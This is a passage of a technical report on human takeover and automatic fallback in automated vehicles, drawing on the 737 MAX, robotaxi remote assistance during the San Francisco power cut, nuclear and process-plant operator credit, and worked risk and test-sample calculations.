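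A high reading from either of two sensors could trigger MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push the nose down again 5 seconds later if the reading stayed high. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces these assumptions to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The passage it quotes doesn't define "immediate" in seconds.

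On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for the parts that supported MCAS. In effect, Boeing gave the pilots safety credit, meaning that it counted their response as part of the required risk reduction.

Boeing tested the response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. The test pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the crews of three real flights did:

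| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then cut power to the stabiliser motor; restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few completely | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement, then apparently cut power to the motor and later restored it | Crashed, killing 157 people |

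No crew began the correct procedure at the first movement. The Lion Air 610 crew responded successfully many times, but had to keep doing so for several minutes. If a crew had a 99% chance of countering each movement, and each attempt were independent, its chance of countering 20 in a row would be only 82%:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The first crew's landing shows that pilots could manage the fault, but not that they would do so immediately or every time. Better information wasn't enough either. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to leave the motor's power off, but the second crash happened four months later.

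The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, and to require other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Where needed, the companies were to change designs, procedures or training to make pilot mistakes less likely and less dangerous. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

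The other recommendations concerned future aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to include those methods in its certification rules. It also asked for standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and for a requirement to install those systems. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and the industry had already called the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

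The 737 MAX returned to service under an FAA directive of November 2020, with software that compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which generally required airliners certified after 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise. Congress later exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX, provided that Boeing made other safety improvements.

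The software change probably matters more, because pilots no longer have to respond correctly again and again when one sensor is faulty.

### Which lessons apply to cars

| | Train on a signalled line | Aircraft | Car on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Trained, on duty and already driving | Trained, often with a second pilot | Any licensed driver, who may be reading at Level 3 |
| What lies ahead | Track that the signalling keeps clear | Terrain on a stored map, and few other aircraft | Traffic, debris and roadworks that the car may have to detect |
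| Where automatic control can end | A stop on protected track | A landing, or a return of control to the pilot | A stop close to moving traffic |

The most useful idea for carmakers is to base an intervention on position and speed instead of signs of inattention. ETCS and Auto GCAS work this way, so they don't need to establish why the operator hasn't acted. A car can do the same for hazards on its map, such as a sharp bend or the end of its operational design domain, and for roadworks in its traffic data.

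This doesn't work for hazards that the car must detect. The terrain on an F-16's map doesn't move, whereas the Fords in the two BlueCruise crashes had to recognise cars that had stopped in a traffic lane. Ford, like the Air Force, had tried to avoid unnecessary interventions, but the limit it put on the cruise control also prevented braking for the stopped cars.

Auto GCAS can wait until the last second because it needs only one brief manoeuvre and clear air above. The closest equivalent in a car, emergency braking, can also act late. Reaching a motorway shoulder takes much longer, about 20 seconds in the earlier roadworks example, so a car that waited until the driver could no longer avoid the hazard would have to stop in its lane.

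Carmakers could be as cautious about brakes as railways are. If they assumed the example car would achieve only about 71% of its planned 4 m/s² deceleration, they would allow it 164 metres to stop from 110 km/h instead of 117. The extra 47 metres makes little difference when the car detects the hazard early. But a train that brakes early mainly delays the trains behind it, while a car that brakes early for no visible reason can cause a collision.

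Employers can train tram drivers and pilots, limit their hours and check their fitness, but two tram drivers still approached the Sandilands curve far too fast. A carmaker has much less control over its customers. Plant operators are more like train drivers in this respect, and a later section covers the rules for relying on their response.

Stopping a train unnecessarily on a signalled railway usually causes only a delay, so engineers can set the system to brake whenever there is doubt. An aircraft cannot stop safely until it lands, so Autoland has to be able to complete the flight. A car can stop fairly safely on a wide, empty shoulder, but on a long bridge without a shoulder it may have to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop.

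The 737 MAX case applies to cars almost unchanged. A failed sensor in a car could trigger a takeover request and several other warnings at once, perhaps while the steering or braking feels different. A manufacturer that tests takeovers with a single clear chime would leave out the other warnings, as Boeing's simulator tests did. It should reproduce the fault, with every warning and change in handling it causes, and test drivers who don't know what has failed.

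## Handing over to remote staff

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software can't work out how to proceed, it sends a request to someone in an operations centre, possibly on another continent. In most fleets that person only gives advice, and the car keeps driving itself. Sometimes the person steers and brakes over the network, which makes a slow or missing response much more dangerous.

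### Advice and remote driving

SAE uses the term "remote assistance" when a distant person supplies information or advice to a driverless vehicle that meets a situation it can't manage, as Brettin and colleagues explain. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the driving in real time.

Suppose a robotaxi finds a lorry unloading in its lane. The car slows or stops, then requests help, sending its camera images and perhaps a proposed route around the lorry. Dispatch software passes the request to an available remote agent, who approves the route or suggests another. The car checks the answer against its current sensor data and follows it only if the way is clear. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents do not continuously watch any vehicle. They answer one request, then wait for the next, which may come from a different car.

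A design that doesn't depend on a human response can still include advice from remote staff, provided the vehicle can stay safe while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, formally requires a truck to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. Aurora described this requirement, without giving test results, in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

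Tesla also permits remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

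### Delay, a limited view and a lost connection

A remote driver works from images that are already slightly old, and the car receives each command slightly late. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 milliseconds back. Its agents don't drive, but someone driving over that link at 110 km/h would be 0.38 seconds behind events before adding any reaction time:

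30.6 m/s × 0.38 s ≈ 12 metres

At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the same delay costs only 1.7 metres.

Delay matters less for advice, because the car checks the answer before acting on it, but that check can fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a case that the NTSB investigated, in which a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information. The car's software did not reject it, and the car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The senator's account doesn't establish whether the agent had old images, misread the scene or didn't know the rule.

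An agent may also miss something that a person in the car would notice, either because the cameras and other sensors don't capture it or because it happened before the agent joined. Giving agents more time to look would help, but would lengthen the queue.

The companies that described their fallback said the vehicle would reach a safe state by itself if the connection failed completely. Motional's cars carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, while Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A company can add a second mobile network, but it doesn't control the masts or how many other people use them, so an emergency may increase the number of requests and weaken the connection at the same time.

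### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. It knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo said 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

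Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation spiked. Agents fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

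Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the difficulty came as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about two stops for each of the 829 vehicles, though traffic may have caused some of them. Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

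The people trying to clear the streets also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow advice, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. A company should therefore staff the hotline separately, since a fire crew is most likely to call when many cars need help.

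Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began a software update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews.

The software update addresses the main cause by reducing requests, which shortens the queue. It also means cars will probably cross more junctions without a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are somewhat reassuring, but Waymo doesn't say in its account how many followed an agent's confirmation. Information about power cuts also might not help after an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon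 University, said regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### How long the last car waits

A simple example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 600 vehicles request help at the same moment, and 40 agents need 30 seconds for each request. The agents can serve the vehicles in 15 groups of 40:

600 ÷ 40 = 15 groups

14 × 30 s = 420 s = 7 minutes

The last group waits 7 minutes for help to begin, because 14 other groups go first. The average wait is 3.5 minutes.

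That delay barely changes a monthly average. If the fleet makes another 100,000 requests that month, each with a 5-second wait, the outage raises the average only from 5 seconds to about 6.2. A company could truthfully report that its staff respond within seconds on average, even though some of its cars had blocked a junction for 7 minutes.

A power cut is worse than this example, because a car that gets through one junction with dark signals soon reaches another. Suppose each car drives for 2 minutes between these junctions and requests help at every one. The 40 agents can answer 80 requests a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer once every 7.5 minutes. In that time, it drives for 2 minutes, spends half a minute with an agent and waits for 5 minutes.

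| Agents | Signals at which a car requests help | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All | 5 min |
| 80 | All | 1 min 15 s |
| 120 | All | None, if requests arrive evenly |
| 40 | One in five | None, if requests arrive evenly |

Reducing the number of requests by four-fifths works as well here as tripling the staff, and is far cheaper than keeping 80 extra agents on duty for an event that may happen once a year. But the company has to be sure that the cars can handle four-fifths of the junctions alone.

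The average response time is a poor guide to safety when one event can trigger many requests. A designer should work out how long the last vehicle would wait, then give every vehicle a tolerable way to wait that long. At a dark junction, a car could pull in to the kerb before reaching the crossing, or turn onto a quieter street. The car should also have a time limit, after which it stops waiting for advice and moves to a safer place by itself.

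The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. An agent who takes the oldest request could spend 30 seconds advising a car that is still blocked by another. Companies can also limit demand. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. This works best when demand rises slowly, because cars already on the road still need help.

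### What the Markey inquiry found

To calculate such a queue for a real fleet, an outsider would need to know how many agents are on duty, how often cars request help and how long each request takes. Markey sent each company 14 questions covering much of this in February 2026 and published the replies in March.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|---|
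| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
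| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 ms |

Only Waymo's letter gave the number of staff on duty, about 70 worldwide for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The 70 include a specialist team in the United States that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary requests.

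Agents' training and working conditions vary by company. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo retests its agents every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Long shifts could make agents slower or less careful, as monotonous driving does, but the letters contain no data on this.

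The delays in the table include only the time data takes to travel. They leave out the time a request spends in the queue and the time the agent needs to understand it. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time until a person begins to help. In its letter, sent two months after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said that cars receive an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gave no worst case.

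All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure how well the cars drive, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of requests that agents do have to answer, which determines how long the queue gets. Tesla did not answer the question, which matters more because its staff can drive the cars.

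The office of Senator Edward J. Markey also criticised Waymo's use of overseas agents, partly because of the longer delay. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference to advice that takes several seconds to arrive. The concern about licences is more serious, since an agent who has never driven in the United States may not know when to stop for a school bus. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex work for its US staff. Separate error rates for the two groups would help settle the question, but the letter doesn't include them.

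Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he would introduce a bill with standards for the location of staff, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A requirement to report the longest waits during a citywide event would be more useful than a limit on transmission delay, which would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco.

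### Driving only where the vehicle can stop alone

Companies that use remote driving often choose roads with good network coverage. Brettin and colleagues argue that a safety case should not be based on coverage, because nobody can guarantee a mobile connection. They would allow remote driving or assistance only where the separate stopping system they propose could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the link failed.

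Remote staff could then no longer take a car through every situation that its automated system can't handle. In the researchers' example, on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit, the limits depend on the weather:

| Weather | Who or what drives | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | The automated system | The automated system keeps driving |
| Rain | A remote driver, or the automated system with remote advice | The separate system stops the vehicle |
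| Snow | Nobody, because neither system can cope | The vehicle should already have stopped |

An authority could use these limits to permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter. The vehicle would also have to detect the first snow while it was still able to stop.

The main advantage is that a dropped connection would interrupt a journey without putting anyone in danger. Engineers would then have to prove the reliability of the vehicle's equipment, which they control, instead of a mobile network's. Good coverage would still matter, because frequent stops would make the service unpleasant and expose the car to traffic.

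The main objection is that a vehicle with such a system is effectively at Level 4, as the researchers acknowledge, and many companies turn to remote staff because Level 4 is hard to achieve. The researchers have not yet tested their concept on a vehicle. One of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

A low speed limit can make stopping easier. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs only about 2.5 metres to stop from Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, compared with 117 metres from 110 km/h. The car could still stop across a busy lane, so the company would also have to restrict where staff may drive remotely.

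The San Francisco power cut suggests an addition to the proposal: the vehicle should treat too long a wait for an answer like a lost connection, and move out of traffic while it still has room. Waymo attributed the delays there to a backlog of requests, so a car could have had a working connection and still received no answer. A stopping system that reacts only to a lost signal would have left that car waiting in the road.

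## Calculating the remaining risk and testing the human part

A designer who relies on a person in the driver's seat or an operations centre has to decide how much safety credit to give the human response. Designers of nuclear plants normally give operators no credit for the first half hour after a fault. Designers of process plants usually assume that an operator will fail to deal with an alarm one time in ten, and they give even that much credit only under certain conditions.

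### How much credit other industries give

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, says safety systems should cope with a fault for about 30 minutes without help from the operator. If a fault needs a faster response, the equipment should start automatically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant as examples, and expects each plant to justify the time it uses.

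ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and the figure is not based on measurements of how long operators take. The principle requires designers to install equipment that can cope without operators, such as a large enough supply of cooling water. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands why.

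Suppose an operator needs 12 minutes to notice a fault, diagnose it and plan a response, then 10 minutes to carry it out. The safety analyst has to start the 10 minutes at minute 30 and show that finishing at minute 40, rather than minute 22, is still soon enough. If noticing, diagnosing and planning take 35 minutes, the 10 minutes start at minute 35.

In the meantime, operators may start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly. The United Nations rules for cars give drivers more power, allowing them to override the automation at any time.

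The rule covers the faults that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. For rarer and more severe accidents, the IAEA allows realistic estimates of what operators will do. ONR does too, but treats claims about early action in a severe accident with considerable caution.

ONR also accepts that some people can respond sooner. Its example is a crane driver who is already handling the load, hears a clear alarm and always has the same simple response, stopping the crane. Someone reading in a Level 3 car would be a poor candidate for this exception, because they are not yet involved in the driving and, at roadworks, have to choose between braking, merging and stopping.

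Chemical plants and refineries give operators credit much sooner. Their engineers often use layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose the level in a tank rises too high once every 10 years. If the operator fails to respond one time in ten and an automatic valve fails one time in 100, the tank overflows once every 10,000 years:

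0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives one in ten as the typical failure rate for an operator in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. A plant that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, which brings stricter engineering requirements. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve they close as one function. A plant therefore can't claim a tenfold reduction for the alarm and another for the operator who responds to it.

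Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out conditions for the tenfold credit. An IPL is an independent protection layer, and the three work for a process safety consultancy. A Level 3 car would have trouble meeting most of their conditions:

| Condition in a process plant | Equivalent in a Level 3 car |
|---|---|
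| The operator did not cause the problem | No credit if the car requests a takeover because the driver seems to be asleep |
| No single failure disables both the operator's alarm and another safeguard | The takeover request and the automatic stop share no vulnerable part |
| The operator has more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or more than 10 in the plant | The driver may have only 10 seconds |
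| The operator has written steps for that alarm | The driver knows what to do for each kind of request |
| The site trains everyone who may have to respond, and tests them periodically | The manufacturer trains and retests every owner |

The time limit alone makes it hard to justify using the figure for drivers, who may get one-thirtieth of the shortest time that Bridges and colleagues recommend. Plants don't always meet the conditions either. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot questions whether plants do enough to ensure that operators succeed 90% of the time.

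Bridges and colleagues also estimate failure rates with a scoring method adapted from the nuclear industry. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, then adjusts for practice and working conditions. For someone who handles or practises a particular alarm once a year, the practice formula gives:

0.0008 × (250 ÷ 1)^0.6 ≈ 0.022

High stress doubles that figure. A boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies it by 5, which brings the failure rate to about 22%, too high for any credit. The multipliers rest partly on the consultancy's own judgement and data, and its method is for plant operators. But a driver supervising a Level 2 car on a long motorway journey is doing the same kind of task, usually with less training than a plant operator.

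### A formula for the remaining risk

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate of the risk that remains in a handover design:

- λ is the number of takeover requests per hour of automated driving.
- q is the chance of non-response.
- h is the chance that a human takeover ends in harm.
- f is the chance that the automatic fallback ends in harm.

Each request has two possible outcomes. The person takes over in a share (1 − q) of cases, and a fraction h of those end in harm. In the remaining share q, the car has to bring itself to a stop, and a fraction f of those cases end in harm. Adding the two gives R, the expected number of harmful events per hour:

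R = λ[(1 − q)h + qf]

A driver who switches off the automation and then swerves into a lorry counts under h, because the automatic fallback has no chance to act. "Harm" also has to mean the same thing in both terms, for example a crash that injures someone.

Suppose the car requests a takeover once every 10 hours (λ = 0.1), people fail to respond 1% of the time (q = 0.01), one takeover in 10,000 ends in harm (h = 0.0001) and so does one automatic stop in 1,000 (f = 0.001). All four values are invented. With both a request and a fallback, the risk is:

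0.1 × [(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.001)] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is one harmful event in about 92,000 hours. If the car has no fallback and every missed request ends in harm, f is 1 and the risk rises to about 1.0 × 10⁻³, or one event in 990 hours. A car that never requests a handover and always stops itself has a risk of λf = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or one event in 10,000 hours.

The 1% is the least certain of these values, so the table repeats the calculation with others. The typical process-industry figure is 10%, and the nuclear rule would give 100%, because every motorway handover ends well before 30 minutes.

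| Chance of non-response | Request, no fallback | Request and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If non-response rises from 1% to 10%, the risk grows tenfold without a fallback but less than doubles with one. The fallback is therefore most useful to a designer who doesn't know how often people will respond.

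Even at 1% non-response, asking the person to take over makes the car in this example about nine times safer than stopping every time. The benefit is greater where stopping is more dangerous. In the earlier example of cars that stood in a traffic lane for 4 minutes, about 3% of stops ended in a crash. With f at 0.03, the risk is 3.0 × 10⁻³ per hour if the car always stops, but 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if it asks first.

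Leaving the person out lowers the risk only if the automatic fallback is safer than a human takeover. Subtracting the risk of the fallback alone from the risk of the combined design shows why:

R − λf = λ(1 − q)(h − f)

The result is positive only when f is smaller than h. How often people respond affects the size of the difference but not which design is safer. Suppose engineers improve the fallback until one stop in 20,000 ends in harm (f = 0.00005), while takeovers stay as dangerous as before. The combined design then has a risk of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the car that always stops itself has half that. Always stopping would also interrupt more journeys, but that is only an inconvenience.

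The formula can also help a designer decide what to improve next. At 1% non-response, bad takeovers cause about 91% of the remaining risk. Making the fallback ten times safer would only reduce the total from 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, whereas halving the danger of a takeover would reduce it to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. Clearer information about the lane closure, or a slower approach to it, would therefore reduce the risk more than another backup brake. Once non-response exceeds about 9%, automatic stops cause more harm than takeovers, and improving the fallback becomes the priority.

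### What the formula leaves out

The formula begins with a takeover request, so it omits every hazard that the car fails to recognise. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses this gap by covering hazards from inadequate specification or performance as well as from faults. For example, a working camera might not recognise a stationary car at night. If a car misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours and one in ten of those misses ends in harm, the extra risk is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which nearly doubles the total for the combined design.

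Shared failures can do far more damage to the estimate. The calculation assumes that the fallback is just as likely to work when nobody responds as at any other time. Suppose that in one case in 100, the fault that should trigger a request also silences the alarm and disables the automatic stop, and that each of these cases ends in harm:

0.1 × [(0.99 × 0.000109) + (0.01 × 1)] ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻³ per hour

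The car is then about as dangerous as one with no fallback. A designer should therefore calculate the risk separately for each cause of a request and add the results. Planned motorway exits, power faults and sleeping drivers have different values of q, h and f, and averaging them can hide the worst combination.

The chance of non-response also changes with use. Suppose engineers improve the automation so that λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but complacency raises non-response from 1% to 10%. Without a fallback, the risk stays at about 1.0 × 10⁻³ per hour. With a fallback, it falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Fading skills may also make takeovers more dangerous.

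### How ISO 26262 classifies controllability

Carmakers already have a way to give drivers credit. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, asks engineers to rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often people are exposed to the situation and by its controllability. Autonomous Vehicle International describes controllability as an estimate of a person's ability to override the automation and avoid injury. The standard has four classes:

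| Class | Description | Share of people able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) says that these levels specify which of the standard's requirements apply. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, a fault rated uncontrollable gets the strictest level, D. The same fault gets level C if engineers rate it C2, and B if they rate it C1. Optimistic assumptions about the driver therefore lower the standard for the equipment, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots did on the 737 MAX.

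Automation makes this rating harder to assign. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) identifies a need to re-examine controllability when a person and a machine share control. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) argues that the current method of classifying risk does not account for the influence of driving automation. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be able to correct a steering fault, but a Level 3 user who is reading almost certainly can't if the car will leave its lane in 1.4 seconds, as in the earlier bend example. The engineers should rate that fault C3 while the automation is on, whatever its rating in manual driving.

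Engineers can base the rating on expert judgement or on a test. Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015), in *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, had expert motorcyclists ride through simulated faults and assign a class to each. The riders gave similar answers, and all of them rated unintended slowing in a turn C0, which suggests that experts can apply the classes consistently. Their ratings don't show how an ordinary rider who wasn't expecting a fault would cope, and they are probably an even poorer guide to how a driver whose attention is elsewhere would.

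ISO 26262 suggests 20 valid results per scenario for a test with ordinary drivers. If all 20 drivers meet the pass criterion, such as staying in the lane or avoiding a collision, the result is suitable evidence for a C2 rating under the standard.

### How many successes a test needs

Twenty successes out of twenty look convincing but support a fairly weak claim. If each driver succeeds with probability p, and their results are independent, the chance that all n drivers succeed is pⁿ. To find the lowest success rate that the result supports at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

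pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The test therefore supports a success rate of only about 86%, which the standard rounds down to 85%. A design with a lower rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Strictly, even the 90% at the bottom of class C2 needs more people. Rearranging the formula gives the number of successes needed, with no failures, for other rates:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln p, rounded up

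| Success rate to demonstrate | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the requirement. To support 99% with one failure, the manufacturer needs 473 participants instead of 299.

A bad design can also pass the 20-person test by luck. If 5% of drivers would fail, all 20 participants succeed 36% of the time. If 10% would fail, all 20 succeed 12% of the time. A company that ran the test three times with that second design would have a 32% chance of at least one perfect result. A manufacturer should therefore report every test it ran, including those of earlier versions.

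A claim about motorists needs many different people, each facing their first request in a long time. Giving 20 people 15 requests each would produce 300 results, but each slow person would be counted 15 times, and everyone would get faster with practice. The 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis averaged about 35 participants. If everyone in a study of that size succeeded, the result would support a success rate of only about 92%. More than 750 people tested automated vehicles in L3Pilot, the European research project behind the code of practice by Cao and colleagues. If each had faced one request and all had succeeded, the result would support a success rate of about 99.6%.

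Process plants have the same difficulty. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarms with 5 to 12 drills each. Every operator responded correctly and in time. The paper lists the observed failure rate as zero and claims the usual tenfold credit. But five successes support a success rate of only 55%, and 12 support 78%. Pooling all 98 would support 97%, but only if operators are equally reliable across all the alarms and sites. The companies argue that sampling similar tasks in this way is valid, and it may be.

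The drills also didn't test whether the operator would notice the alarm, because a supervisor handed the operator a card describing it. A car test would have the same flaw if an experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder before each request.

Real emergencies are more stressful than drills, and Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for this. Doubling an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so the doubling should apply to the highest failure rate that the data can't rule out. To support a claim of at most a 10% failure rate in a real emergency, the drills would have to support at most 5%, which takes 59 successes without a failure.

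Sleep is even harder to test because few participants will fall asleep naturally during a short simulator session. If 1% of drivers on real journeys are asleep when the car requests a takeover, an experiment in which 299 alert volunteers all take over successfully provides no evidence of how those sleeping drivers would respond.

### What field data can add

Cars on the road produce far more takeover requests than any experiment. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 cars, each of which drives itself for 200 hours a year and requests a takeover once every 10 hours:

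10,000 × 200 × 0.1 = 200,000 requests a year

If drivers fail to respond to 1% of roughly 200,000 takeover requests, the manufacturer records about 2,000 cases. That is enough to measure the rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point and to see how it varies with road type, time of day and trip length.

Field data can also show whether people become less responsive over time. The manufacturer can compare each owner's first month with their twelfth. It should follow the same owners throughout, because those who dislike the system may stop using it, which would make the remaining group look more reliable than it was at the start.

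Harmful events take longer to count. With the invented values used earlier, the fleet would have about 20 harmful takeovers and 2 harmful automatic stops a year. Even if none of the year's 2,000 stops ended in harm, the true rate could still be about one in 670. Near misses, such as a driver braking violently within seconds of taking over, can help. Bridges and colleagues think a plant probably needs more than 15 near-miss reports for each actual loss before it can estimate a failure rate from near misses alone. A car can record hard braking automatically, but the manufacturer still has to show that such events predict crashes.

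The records need careful interpretation because some drivers will have chosen not to respond, as the crew of the King Air did. The fleet data also contain no requests for hazards that the cars failed to recognise, so the manufacturer has to search crash reports and recordings of ordinary driving to find those hazards. If a software update introduces a new alarm or a longer time budget, last year's response rate may no longer apply.

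The biggest drawback of field data is that they arrive only after customers have begun to use the system. A design without a fallback would need the data before its first sale, because the manufacturer would otherwise learn from crashes how often drivers fail to respond. With a fallback, the manufacturer can begin by assuming little or no help from the driver in its risk calculation and collect the data at much lower risk. Cao and colleagues treat the period after production starts as a separate phase of development, partly because ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to monitor their products in the field.

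### Proving the fallback instead

A manufacturer can avoid estimating non-response by assuming that nobody ever takes over. It then has to prove much more about the car. Suppose it aims for no more than one harmful event in 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with the same request rate as before and the same danger in each takeover. The credit that it gives the driver determines how safe the automatic stop must be:

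| Assumed non-response | Highest acceptable chance that a stop ends in harm | Harm-free stops needed to show this | Successful drivers needed to support the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
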